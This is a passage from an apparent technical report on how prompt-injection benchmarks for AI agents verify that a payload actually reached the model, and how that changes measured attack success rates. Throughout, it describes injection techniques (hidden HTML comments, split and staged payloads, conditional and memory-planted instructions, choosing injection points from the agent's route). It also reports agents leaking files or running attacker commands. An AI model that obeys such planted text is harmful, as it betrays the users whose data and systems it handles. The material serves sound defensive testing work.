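Shaw's software rejects a badly placed payload, whereas AgentDojo uses the user task to choose where payloads go. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a function that uses the task's reference sequence of calls to find which tools the task requires, then returns all the placeholders that appear in those tools' output. The standard attack fills every one of these placeholders, so an agent whose task involves several emails may see several copies of the payload.

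A tester building a similar check could put a different harmless marker in each placeholder, run the reference calls without a model and search the outputs for the markers. Each marker found was in a place that the reference solution reads. The check takes almost no compute and would expose a payload that the harness had failed to plant.

Both methods share a weakness, because the reference sequence is only one way to do the task. Suppose a user asks when a lunch with a colleague will take place. The reference solution searches the calendar, so the payload goes into the calendar entry. An agent that searches the inbox and finds the original invitation can answer correctly without opening the calendar. Its pass is vacuous because it never saw the payload, even though the check approved the scenario.

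The opposite mistake is also possible. The reference solution never opens the invitation, so AgentDojo puts no payload there, although a real attacker could easily send one by email. An agent that reads the inbox instead encounters no payload and passes, however badly it would have handled a hostile message. The usual remedy is to list several routes or to ensure that the agent encounters the payload, and each has drawbacks.

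A reference solution describes a task done properly, so it may not predict whether a weak agent will receive the payload. An agent that fails the task may stop before the call that would have returned the payload, or may search for the wrong thing. *What Counts as the Same Task?* ran AgentDojo tasks under eight combinations of model and prompt. Without an attack, the number of successes per combination ranged from one to 11 in the chat service and from zero to seven in the office suite.

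The reference calls also return complete outputs, so if the agent's harness truncates a long page, a marker at the bottom would pass the check but never reach the agent. The tester needs the trace of each run to detect this.

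## Recording exposure during the run

The trace of a run can show whether the agent received the payload, but the evidence is often weaker than it looks. For example, a log entry for opening the vendor checklist does not establish that the hidden comment reached the model.

### From the stored file to the model's input

Evidence of exposure comes in degrees. Each row of this table is stronger evidence than the row above it and still leaves something open.

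| Evidence | Vendor checklist | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The environment contains the payload | The stored file has the hidden comment | The agent may never open the file |
| The agent called the tool that reads it | The trace has a call to the file reader with the right path | The call may have failed or returned only part of the file |
| The tool's output contains the payload | The comment is in the text that the file reader returned | The harness may shorten, summarise or filter the output |
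| The model's input contains the payload | The comment is in the final text that went to the model | The model may be unable to read it in that form |
| The payload is legible in that form | The comment is complete and in plain text | The model may have made nothing of it |
| The model reacts to the payload | The agent mentions the supposed new procedure | The reaction may have another cause |

An agent has been exposed to an attack only if the payload appeared in the model's input in legible form. A record that shows less than this is evidence about the environment or the harness.

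A payload can be in place but inactive. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, attacked three agent programs by sending them tasks from another agent. One attack tried to get the target to install a malicious tool, but in hermes, one of the three programs, a newly installed tool does nothing until the program restarts. Han therefore restarted hermes after each successful installation and ran another test.

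A call to the right tool can also miss the payload. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks in a Linux terminal, where the agent acts only through shell commands, one per turn. Of its 56 attack templates, 50 add the payload at the end of the text that carries it. If an agent prints only the first 20 lines of a long file with the payload at the end, a simple log shows that the agent read the file, even though it did not receive the payload.

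Legibility matters most for web pages, because agents receive them in several forms. A harness may pass on the page's code, a screenshot or the accessibility tree (a text outline that browsers build for screen readers). *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers do not display. An agent that reads the code receives the instruction unless the harness strips comments, but an agent that works from screenshots does not. Text drawn inside an image appears in a screenshot but not in the code. Even in a screenshot, the payload may lie below the visible part of the page, or the harness may shrink the image until the text is illegible.

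Whether an agent can read encoded text depends on its model. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may understand a language or an encoding that a detector does not. By the same reasoning, a weak agent may pass a test only because it could not understand the encoded payload. A tester can check for this by giving the same model the same input in a separate call and asking what the encoded text means. Asking during the trial would draw the agent's attention to the payload.

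A visible reaction is good evidence that the payload arrived, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it did not. Human annotators labelled a sample of runs for Nguyen and colleagues. Of 211 runs that could be scored, the agent complied with the payload in 60, showed awareness of it and declined in 34, and did neither in 117. Those 117 could include agents that read the payload and silently ignored it as well as agents that never received it. (The sample contained extra runs on which automatic judges had disagreed, so these shares do not describe the whole benchmark.)

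### Capturing the model's input

The most direct proof that attack content reached the model is a copy of what the model received. An ordinary harness log may not contain that copy, because it may store each tool output as the tool returned it, before any shortening or filtering.

Han put a gateway between each agent and its model. The gateway relays every request in the format that the model's provider expects and sends a copy of the request and the reply to a separate program, which stores them word for word with the time and the model's name. The agent cannot keep anything it sends to the model out of this record, and the attacker cannot access the record.

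The captured inputs helped to explain why attacks succeeded more often on some agents than on others. Han ran 900 attacks on three agent programs, each combined with five models. The attacks succeeded in 12% of runs with hermes, 24% with openclaw and 45% with Claude Code. In these inputs, hermes had put a warning above the attacker's message saying that the sender was untrusted, openclaw had added only a note that the message came from another agent's channel, and Claude Code had added nothing. In follow-up runs that varied such labels, Han found that the labels markedly improved the models' recognition of malicious content, so an exposure record should include the text around the payload. The warning is probably not the whole explanation, though, because models refused more often inside Claude Code (46%) than inside openclaw (35%).

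A gateway records only the traffic between agent and model, so if the agent program acts without consulting the model, the record shows this at best indirectly, as Han notes. The gateway may also miss web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers, because the results need not pass through the gateway to reach the model.

Saving every full input can also take a lot of storage. Each step sends the whole history again, so a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. Saving only the changes between consecutive inputs takes much less space, and it works as long as software can rebuild each full input exactly.

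### Writing an exposure record

Once the model inputs are on file, most of the remaining work is text search:

1. Give every payload an identifier, and save its exact text under that identifier.
2. Save every model input, with the run, the step and the agent that received it.
3. Search for the payload's text after each transformation: in the tool's output, in the output after shortening, summarising and filtering, and in the final input.
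4. Whenever the final input contains the payload, write an exposure record with the identifier, the step, the form (such as page code or screenshot) and how much of the payload was there.
5. If the run ends without an exposure record, note the last stage at which the payload was present.

For the vendor checklist, the records might show that the model's input contained the complete comment, as plain text, from step 2 to step 6, and that the harness removed it at step 7 when it condensed its history. If the agent obtained the bank details only at step 8, it no longer had the attacker's address when it could have sent them. The trial would then provide little evidence about whether the agent would have leaked the data, even though the payload reached the model.

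The search should cover every input, not only the output of the tool the tester expects to deliver the payload. In one experiment in *Weighing the Envelope*, the user's task required a tool that secretly fetched an attacker's command and ran it. When the tool carried a warning label, agents often read its code first, and in 78 of 180 runs they obtained the attacker's command themselves. A log of only the tool's output would have missed this, because the tool never returned the command.

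An exact search for the payload fails if the harness moves even one line break. Software should first remove differences in formatting and then look for shared runs of words. A payload of 60 words contains 53 overlapping runs of eight words. If a length limit removes the last 20 words, 33 of the 53 runs (62%) survive, even though the missing words may include the address the agent was supposed to write to. A better check is to list in advance the details the attack needs and require all of them.

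For screenshots, the tester can run text-recognition software on the exact image the model received. The tester can also get the payload's position on the page from the browser, which shows whether the payload was inside the screenshot but not whether it was large enough to read.

### Where the search goes wrong

A detail that the attack needs anyway, such as an email address that occurs in no other trial, is a safer identifier than an odd string added to the payload to be easy to find. A model may take the odd string as a sign of a test and become more careful, which would lower the attack success rate for a reason that doesn't apply in ordinary use. The string can also remain after the instruction is gone, for example when a summary keeps a reference number but drops the request beside it.

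Summaries cause the opposite error when they keep the instruction but change the words. Nguyen and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence, using attacks and tasks on which undefended agents often failed. The attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs without a defence. Paraphrasing lowered this by 16.3 percentage points on average, but made the attacks slightly more successful for two of the five models. Many instructions evidently survived in other words, and a word-for-word search could have missed them. When the search finds nothing after a summary, someone has to compare the summary with the payload. A language model can do most of this, but the payload may mislead it too, so a person should check a sample of its judgements.

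When a run uses sub-agents, each exposure record has to name the agent that was exposed. Suppose the main agent hands the vendor checklist to a helper, which has its own input and returns a short report. The helper receives the hidden comment, but only the main agent has the email tool needed to carry out the attack. If the report leaves out the comment, the main agent is never exposed. A log that records only "exposed: yes" for the whole run doesn't show whether the exposed agent could have carried out the attack.

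An attacker can also split a payload into pieces. Chang and colleagues call an attack "multi-payload" if it needs complementary instructions or data from several inputs that the attacker controls. Each piece can look harmless, and a detector that checks inputs one at a time may pass them all. If the model has to combine the text of the pieces, the attack is present only when they are all in the same input. Write Eᵢ for the set of steps at which piece i is in the model's input. The attack is then complete at the steps in

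E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ

where ∩ means the steps that the sets have in common. If one piece is present from step 2 to step 5 and the other from step 7 to step 9, each has an exposure record but the intersection is empty. The agent never had the whole attack in front of it.

This rule is too strict for attacks that work in stages. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a web page contains instructions for a coding agent to start a server that shares its working files and then visit a second page. The second page contains instructions to open that server to the internet. The server keeps running even if the first page's text has left the input, so only the order of the pages matters. The agent reaches the second page only by obeying the first. If it refuses after reading the first page, it never receives the second payload, but the trial is still a valid example of resistance. The tester should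 require exposure to the first stage and treat exposure to later stages as a measure of the attack's progress.

Some payloads arrive intact but don't take effect immediately. Chang and colleagues describe instructions that apply only under a condition, such as a later request to pay an invoice. If the user in the test asks only for a summary of the invoice, the agent has received the payload, but the condition for acting on it has not been met. The record therefore needs a field for whether the condition was met. Other payloads are meant to enter the agent's long-term memory and take effect in a later session, where they may look like trusted guidance, so logging has to continue into that session.

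### Void trials and blocked attacks

A tester should treat a trial as void if the payload never arrived, but as a valid result if the defence under test removed it. Both kinds of trial end with no harm and no payload in the model's input, so the tester cannot distinguish them by the final state of the environment.

The four outcomes in *Weighing the Envelope* come from the earlier paper by Han, which gives these shares for its 900 attacks:

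| Class | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.1% |
| B | The model began the harmful part and stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| C | The model did as the attacker asked, and the agent software blocked it | 9.1% |
| D | The attacker obtained the data | 27.0% |

A developer learns much more from the split than from the 27% alone. For every nine attacks that succeeded, the agent software stopped about three that had already got past the model. But none of the classes covers an attack that never arrived. Han hardly needed such a class, because the attacker sent the message straight to the target agent. Han also tested agents without permission levels for incoming tasks, partly because a rejection at the authentication stage would not have fitted any of the classes.

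The gap matters more in *Weighing the Envelope*, where the attacker plants a malicious tool described as reporting a computer's status. The user asks for a status check without naming the tool. The tool's description is in the model's input, but nothing in the description looks hostile, and the harmful command comes from elsewhere when the tool runs. Class A covers both agents that avoid harm by reading the code and refusing and agents that avoid it simply by using a shell command instead.

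The experiments include a control for this. With no warning label and no planted memories, agents avoided the malicious tool in 17 of 180 runs, which count as refusals. In a separate experiment using a harmless tool with the same name and description, agents avoided it in 13 of 180 runs, so most of the 17 refusals may have been habit. With the strong warning label, agents avoided the malicious tool in 163 runs and the harmless one in 87. The larger difference suggests that reading the code helped them recognise the malicious tool, but the results also show that avoidance alone is weak evidence of recognition. *Weighing the Envelope* makes a similar point about a test that offered agents a malicious tool and a harmless one together. In that test, openclaw with one of the models called neither tool in 95% of unlabelled runs and still completed every task.

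Class B has a related problem, because *The Envelope Layer* (2026), by the same author, includes runs in which the harmful action failed for reasons unrelated to the agent software's defences. A run that crashed would then be in the same class as one in which the model decided against the action. In Han's method, an AI judge can answer "unable to judge", and a person then decides, but this option covers missing evidence rather than missing payloads.

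Adding a fifth class for void trials would fix most of this, provided the tester gives separate verdicts on the model and on the product around it:

| What the log shows | Verdict on the model | Verdict on the product |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the file | Void | Void |
| A length limit cut the payload off | Void | Usually void |
| The filter under test removed the payload | Void | Blocked |
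| The model read the payload and did only the user's task | Resisted | Resisted |
| The model tried to send the data, and the software stopped it | Failed | Blocked |

The length limit is the hardest case because it is part of the product and did prevent harm, but an attacker could get round it by moving the payload to the top of the page. The tester should do the same and rerun the trial. If a developer relies on the limit as a defence, the test should include payloads in several positions.

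Testers can credit a filter with a block only if the log shows the payload in the filter's input and not in its output. A test of an email assistant could record separately whether the search retrieved the hostile email, whether the detector caught it and whether the agent sent the data out. If the test recorded only whether the agent sent the data, any detector would appear to work perfectly when the search never retrieved the email.

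### Comparing runs with and without the attack

Nguyen and colleagues built much of this logging into *INFUSE*. Software around the agent's tools assigns each action, together with its output, to one of 15 types. Twelve are ways of taking in information, such as reading a file, a log or an error message, and three are ways of writing it. The log stores the actions and outputs along with their types, and records which attacked objects were involved. Testers can use the types to compare attacks by the route through which they arrived. The types alone don't prove exposure, because a file read gets the same type whether the agent read the whole file or only its first lines. To check what the agent read, a tester can search the stored output after the run.

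The benchmark also pairs attacked runs with ordinary ones. It has 41,824 runs with an attack and 720 without, one for each combination of 40 tasks and 18 models. (The nineteenth model, Claude 3 Haiku, went out of service before its ordinary runs.) Nguyen and colleagues use the pairs to measure how much an attack disrupts the user's task, but the pairs can also help assess exposure. If an agent never opened a file in the ordinary run, it was unlikely to encounter a payload in that file in the attacked run. A single ordinary run is only a rough guide, since the same agent may open different files next time.

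Ordinary runs can also help catch scoring errors. *INFUSE* scores each attack with an AI judge and with fixed checks for traces such as a changed file. In 1,022 runs, only the fixed checks reported a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the runs on which the two methods disagreed. Where only the fixed checks had reported a success, the usual reason was an action that the agent would have taken anyway. Finding the same action in the ordinary run would suggest that the fixed checks were wrong.

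The lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from runs that hit a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. A run that stops early may end before the agent receives the payload, or after the agent receives it but just before it acts on it. The log could distinguish these cases, and only runs that ended before the agent received the payload are void for lack of exposure.

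Differences in exposure may also explain part of a sharp drop in attack success between harnesses. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own harness and ran them again in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 102 succeeded again. Some decline was likely because they had picked combinations that worked the first time, and some of those successes were luck. The new harnesses may also have made the models more resistant. But they give the model structured tools instead of the original's bare command line, and an agent that reads files differently may never print the line that contains the payload. Exposure records from both sets of runs would show how much of the drop came from payloads that no longer reached the model.

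## Making sure the agent and the attack meet

An exposure record can show that a trial was void, but the tester still gets no usable result from it. Agents given the same task take different routes, so a payload at a fixed point reaches only some of them. The agent that gets lost most often may then look the safest because it rarely reaches the payload. To avoid this, a tester can start the agent at the payload, place the payload on whatever route the agent takes, or write tasks that the agent can't finish without reading the payload.

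### Starting the agent at the payload

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a whole computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent works on an Ubuntu machine whose browser opens private copies of a Reddit-style forum, a file-sharing service and a chat service. The user asks it to do a task on the machine, such as installing a package that a forum post describes. The post also contains instructions to delete, alter or leak the user's files, or to disrupt the machine. Nine user goals, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording make 864 tests.

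In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the attacked page, so Liao and colleagues scripted the first actions to open it before the agent takes over. The agent still works in a live environment, unlike the models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which continued a prewritten conversation. The agent can leave the page, and some agents used part of their ten-step limit doing so to check that they were in the right forum. The testers then reworded the user's requests to make clear that the agent was already in the right place, so the task changed slightly as well as the starting point.

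They also ran 50 of the tasks from the beginning, so the agent had to find its own way to the page. They included two versions of OpenAI's Operator. The normal version asks the user to confirm critical actions and has a detector for injections. In the other, the user approves everything.

| Agent | ASR with direct placement | ASR in full runs | Full runs that reached the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 11% (5 of 46) |
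| Operator without checks | 94% | 42% | 54% (21 of 39) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 71% (25 of 35) |

The last column leaves out the trials in which the agent never reached the attacked page. Failed navigation clearly matters, since it accounts for 11 of the 50 full runs for Operator without checks and 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But large gaps remain without those trials, so exposure does not explain the whole difference. (Dropping them can also introduce bias, because the tasks on which an agent gets lost may differ from the rest.)

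Much of the remaining gap may come from how the testers counted. With direct placement, they ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. The full runs have one outcome per task, which suggests a single run each. The published results for all 864 tests make it possible to estimate how much this matters, because they give the share of attacks that worked at least once, at least twice and all three times. The average of these three shares is the success rate of a single run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this is

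(42.9% + 32.5% + 21.6%) / 3 = 32.3%

so a single run has about three quarters of the reported rate of 42.9%. The same calculation gives 57% of the reported rate for Operator without checks and 39% for Operator. Applied to the 50 tasks, these ratios turn 46%, 94% and 100% into about 18%, 54% and 75%, which is close to the last column of the table. The match is partly luck. On tasks that nearly always fall to the attack, three runs add less than they do on average, so the true correction is probably smaller. Still, the number of runs could account for a good part of what failed navigation leaves unexplained.

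The choice of tasks also widens the gap. The testers picked the 50 tasks with the highest ASR in the direct-placement tests, and tasks picked for a high score usually score lower when rerun, wherever the agent starts. The step limits narrow the gap, since agents had 50 steps in full runs and only ten with direct placement.

Liao and colleagues read through every full run and sorted the outcomes, adding four newer Claude models that they tested only in full runs:

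| Agent | Never reached the page | Ignored the payload | Noticed it, or a check stopped the agent | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 33 | 2 | 5 |
| Operator without checks | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 |
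| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped without explanation in ten runs. Even counting those, its outcomes add up to 47 rather than 50, so its published ASR of 60% is approximate. The 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 is 38 of 46 runs.

Navigation failures had little effect on the results for Operator with its checks on. It missed the page four times, while its checks stopped 33 runs. With the checks off, Operator did not act on the payload in 16 runs. Those runs are harder to interpret because, without exposure records, we can't tell in how many of them the agent received the payload.

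Direct placement also can't make an attack succeed if the agent lacks the skill to carry it out. GPT-4o had the highest ASR in the direct tests, 66%, but it never leaked a file through the forum, although it tried in 88% of those tests.

### Bringing the payload to the agent

Scripting a start page for every task is laborious, and on a phone a task may run through several apps. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, let the agent start normally and choose the injection point from the route it takes. Their system, MobileProbe, works in an Android emulator:

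1. An agent performs ordinary tasks while software saves each screen and its layout. The software groups screens by type, such as a message thread or a product page.
2. For each type, it separates what is the same on every screen from what varies, such as the contact's name. Together these form a template that can recognise one particular conversation.
3. A person specifies where outsiders can write in each app, for example in product reviews or the body of a message.
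4. The agent under test does the user's task once without an attack. A language model scores each step that matches a template from 1 to 5 on three points: how relevant the screen is to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how close the agent's reasoning is to what the attacker wants. The step with the highest average becomes the injection point.
5. In the attacked run, a background app watches the screen. When the chosen page appears, it draws the payload over the page in matching type, and it removes the payload when the agent leaves.

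The background app also records whether it displayed the payload during the run. This trigger signal does not show whether the payload reached the model's input, so it does not fully establish exposure.

The benchmark has 83 attacks, of which 44 use text in messages, posts and listings and 39 use a fake dialog box in an app that the attacker has repackaged. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the injection point. In the first, a security researcher does each task by hand and picks a place. The second takes the points that MobileProbe chose for an agent with a different underlying model, and the third uses the agent's own ordinary run. The table gives the share of tasks in which the payload never appeared:

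| Injection point chosen from | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with a second model for screen actions | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security researcher's run | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Another agent's run | 12.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| The agent's own run | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

GUI-Owl, a model small enough to run on a phone, completes only about a quarter of ordinary tasks. It missed the researcher's payloads in about 19 of 83 tasks, compared with 10 or 11 for the two Gemini agents. Placing payloads at points chosen from GUI-Owl's own run reduced its misses to about five. For the Gemini agents, points chosen from another agent's run were not much better than the researcher's, so the improvement comes mainly from matching the points to the agent under test. The remaining misses occur because an agent does not always repeat its own route. Several ordinary runs per task would better show where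 it tends to go.

The effect of these misses on the ASR is less clear. All the attack methods that Jin and colleagues compared used the injection points that MobileProbe chose, so the experiments do not measure ASR at fixed points. MobileProbe had an ASR of 85.1% for both GUI-Owl and Gemini. If an attack works equally well wherever the agent meets it, a rough calculation with the miss rates of the researcher's points lowers the ASR to about 70% for GUI-Owl and 78% for Gemini. GUI-Owl would then look safer only because it misses the injection points more often. The real effect could be smaller, because the program may try up to 15 times per task and can make up for a miss.

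The wording of the payload mattered far more than its position. At the same injection points, payloads adapted from older benchmarks had an attack success rate of 6.8% against Gemini, compared with 85.1% for payloads that MobileProbe refined.

*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, also starts from the agent's own route, in this case through a website, but it plants text in the site itself instead of drawing it over the screen. It records everything the agent sends to its model during an ordinary run. It then ranks the parts of the pages that the agent saw, such as a comment or an issue title, by how visible they are to the agent, what account rights an attacker would need to write there, and how much text fits without truncation.

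The system next puts a harmless placeholder in the highest-ranked spot and runs the agent again to find the first model input that contains it. It tests candidate payloads by substituting them for the placeholder in that input, which takes much less computation than a full run each time. When a payload seems to divert the model, the system plants it and runs the whole task. If the attack then fails, the system changes either the wording or the location, depending on whether the payload reached the model, much as *ANGLER* does.

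The success of an attack depended on where the payload was placed. On a busy forum, attacks in new posts mostly failed because other posts buried them before the agent saw them, while attacks in replies to existing posts worked well. In a code repository, comments on existing issues worked best. A designer who always put the payload in a new forum post would have recorded many vacuous passes. However, Syros and colleagues set out to find attacks and do not report how often payloads missed the agent, so their results cannot show how much exposure improved.

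The placeholder also shows when in a run the agent receives the payload. An agent that receives it late has a longer history and may have already finished most of the user's task. Direct placement removes this variation by putting the payload at the start, which may make agents look more vulnerable than they would be later in a run. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports scenarios in which only an early payload succeeded, which is consistent with this, although some of the later payloads may never have reached the agent. To separate the effect of timing from that of missed exposure, a tester could plant the same payload early and late and compare only the runs in which the agent received it.

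### Tasks that need the attacked page

If the user's task depends on information next to the payload, the agent has a reason to go there, so the tester does not have to script its route. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) groups its tests by how closely the attack is tied to the user's task.

The 42 separated tasks are adapted from WASP. The user wants the agent to comment on or react to an issue or forum post, and the payload is usually in the text of that issue or post. The agent can write its comment without using anything in the payload. The 65 interleaved tasks come from RedTeamCUA. In these, the payload is mixed in with the instructions the agent needs and presents the harmful action as a required first step.

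Without a defence, attacks succeeded far more often on interleaved tasks than on separated ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the attack success rate was 46.2% on interleaved tasks and 4.8% on separated ones, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. For GPT-5.6-Luna, with one run per task, the rates were 38.5% and 7.1%.

Exposure is probably not the main reason. In most separated tasks the agent has to handle the post that contains the payload, so the text is likely to be on its screen. The two suites also differ in their websites, the attacker's goals and how much work the attack takes. Seip and colleagues point out that an agent may seem to resist an attack only because following it is too much work, so they varied the number of pages the agent must visit. They also rewrote the interleaved payloads to be less conspicuous.

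The direct placement tests suggest another explanation, because every agent in them started on the attacked page. Operator without checks had an ASR of 41% when the user gave only a general request and 21% when the user described the task in detail. When the user wanted the agent only to report the right command and not run it, the rate was about 1% (in tests that used only payloads written in ordinary language). Liao and colleagues found the same order for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 47%, 39% and 0%. The agents had about the same opportunity to read the payload in all three cases, but the user left different amounts of the work to the page. Interleaved tasks therefore change how much an agent relies on hostile text as well as whether it sees the text.

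A task can also look interleaved without being so. In one version of the tasks, the user names both the package to install and the tool to install it with, so a capable agent could finish in a terminal without looking at the forum. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed requests leave little need for the screen. A tester can find these tasks by removing the useful content from the page and running the agent without an attack. If the agent still completes the task, it doesn't need the page, and the payload there may go unread.

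A request can also be too vague. If the user tells the agent to install whatever package a thread recommends, the agent has to read the thread, but it also has permission to trust what strangers wrote there. Seip and colleagues consider some requests of this kind impossible to complete safely, and their defended agent asks the user for more detail. Failures on such tasks are real, but they depend partly on what the user delegated. The request can instead describe what the package does, so that the agent needs the page to find the name but can check the name against the request.

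A third suite, of 78 tasks, contains attacks that replace a piece of information instead of adding a new action. In one group, the user wants to send a sales report to a colleague, and the mailbox contains a message from a stranger with a very similar address. In half the cases the colleague's real message is visible at once, and in the other half the agent has to scroll to find it. The exposure record should therefore show whether the agent saw the real address as well as the false one. An agent that saw both and chose the wrong one made a different mistake from one that saw only the false address and didn't look further, although the report reaches the attacker either way.

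### Whether forced exposure overstates the risk

All these methods expose agents to hostile text more often than ordinary use would. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses. Even on tasks chosen for testing, attackers often have nowhere to insert text. Jin and colleagues began with 117 phone tasks and found an opening for at least one of their two attacks in 65. Their attack success rate of 85% covers only those 65 tasks. It was measured with an attacker who could try 15 payloads and had found the injection point by watching the agent do the same task beforehand, so it does not measure a phone user's risk of harm.

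Direct placement also removes decisions by the agent that can protect the user. For example, an agent can avoid an attack by leaving a suspicious message unopened, but a test that opens the message for the agent doesn't measure this.

Reaching the payload takes skill, and agents are becoming more skilled. In the full runs in *RedTeamCUA*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the page with the payload in 15 of 50 runs and Claude Opus 4 in 11, but the three newer models failed at most twice each. The attack success rate rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. A team that relied on the older model's navigation failures for protection would have lost it within a few model generations. Attackers can also make agents more likely to encounter the payload, for instance by replying to popular posts instead of starting new ones.

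This reply is convincing for pages that the task requires, but weaker for pages that it doesn't, because a more skilled agent may find a shorter route or already know the answer. Greater skill also doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their harder tasks to two newer models, with the provider's own safeguards switched on. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten, and none of the attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight and was deceived by a false sender in the other two. Ten tasks are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that an agent can be good at both reaching hostile content and resisting it.

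Forced exposure is therefore best suited to measuring how an agent treats hostile text, and full runs are needed to measure how often it meets that text. The attack success rate (ASR) from full runs alone can stay the same even when an agent's behaviour changes a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an ASR of 50%. The older model missed the page in 15 runs, and in seven more it tried to carry out the attack and failed. The newer one reached the page every time, recognised the attack in 25 runs and carried it out in the other 25. Better navigation would therefore make only the older model more dangerous.

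## Computing attack rates when some attacks were never seen

Even careful tests usually include some trials in which the payload never reached the agent. A tester can keep these trials in the denominator of the attack success rate or remove them, and the two rates can differ a lot.

### Two denominators

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, tested six agents on 142 tasks in real Android apps. They planted payloads in emails, web pages, social posts, stored files and tool outputs, ran each task once per agent, and gave every run one of five labels:

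- Executed: the attacker's goal came about.
- Partial: the agent took at least one step towards that goal but did not complete it.
- Defended: the attack failed and the agent completed the user's task.
- Stalled: the agent saw the payload and did not act on it, but failed the user's task.
- Run failed: the agent never reached the payload.

Chen and colleagues compute an exposure-conditioned ASR by dropping the "run failed" trials and dividing the number of executed and partial attacks by the number of remaining trials. This gives (76 + 11) / 130 = 66.9% for Gemini-3-Pro and (29 + 7) / 89 = 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for phone screens. Dividing by all 142 tasks instead gives 61.3% and 25.4%.

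The rate over all trials is useful for deciding whether to deploy the current version of an agent, because an agent that gets lost before it reaches the payload does no harm. It doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use, though, since every task in the benchmark contains an attack. The exposure-conditioned rate shows how the agent behaves once it reads hostile text, which matters if, for example, the next version will navigate better.

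An attack rate whose denominator includes attacks the agent never saw can make the agent seem more resistant than it is. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the published odds correspond to 12 successes in 20 scenarios when the payload was in the first tool output, four when it was in the second, two in the third and none after that. The paper attributes this decline to tasks that ended before the agent encountered the payload.

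The attack rate also depends on whether partial attacks count as successes. Chen and colleagues count them, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a higher rate than GUI-Owl, another phone model (47.5% against 44.3%). If only completed attacks count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lower rate (33.3% against 36.8%). The term "conditional ASR" is ambiguous. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses a conditional rate whose denominator is the trials in which the agent completed the user's task.

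### Errors in the count of exposed trials

Chen and colleagues' figures of 130 and 89 are estimates. A program first checks the final state of the phone and counts the run as defended if the agent completed the user's task without harm. The published procedure doesn't check whether the agent saw the attack in these runs, so some may be vacuous passes in which the agent took another route and never encountered it. Counting those runs as defended would make an agent look safer than it is.

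A language model judges the runs in which neither the attack nor the user's task succeeded. It must choose "run failed" when it lacks evidence that the agent saw the payload. This rule probably removes some cases of real resistance and makes the agent look less safe. A human expert relabelled 76 of these runs, from Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had seen the payload. With the expert's labels, Gemini-3-Pro's rate would be 87/128, or 68.0%, which is a small change. Nobody did this check for MAI-UI-8B, which has 53 failed runs.

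Comparisons between types of attack have a similar problem when exposure is easier to detect for one type than another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, searched the logs of an agent-safety benchmark for the first exposure in each run. They found it for 96.65% of payloads in service responses, but only 69.31% of those in local files, memory or tool descriptions. Suppose an agent receives 100 payloads in service responses and 100 in local files, and obeys 20 of each, and the tester always recognises exposure when an attack succeeds. If the search finds 97% of the other 80 exposures for service responses and 69% for local files, the conditional rates are about 20/98, or 20%, and 20/75, or 27%, although the agent obeyed both kinds equally often.

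### How each agent selects its own test

Suppose the exposure records are perfect and two agents treat hostile text identically. Each obeys 20% of the payloads it reaches in short tasks and 60% of those it reaches in long tasks. The test has 50 tasks of each kind, with one payload per task. Agent A reaches every payload and obeys 10 + 30 = 40 of 100, or 40%. Agent B reaches all the payloads in the short tasks but only ten in the long ones, and obeys 10 + 6 = 16 of 60, or 27%. Agent B's rate is about a third lower because most of the payloads it reached were in short tasks, where both agents obey less often.

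Chen and colleagues suggest that the specialised phone models have lower rates largely because they often fail before reaching the payload. But the denominator no longer includes those failures, so they can lower the rate only indirectly, if the agent would have been more likely to obey the payloads it missed than the ones it read.

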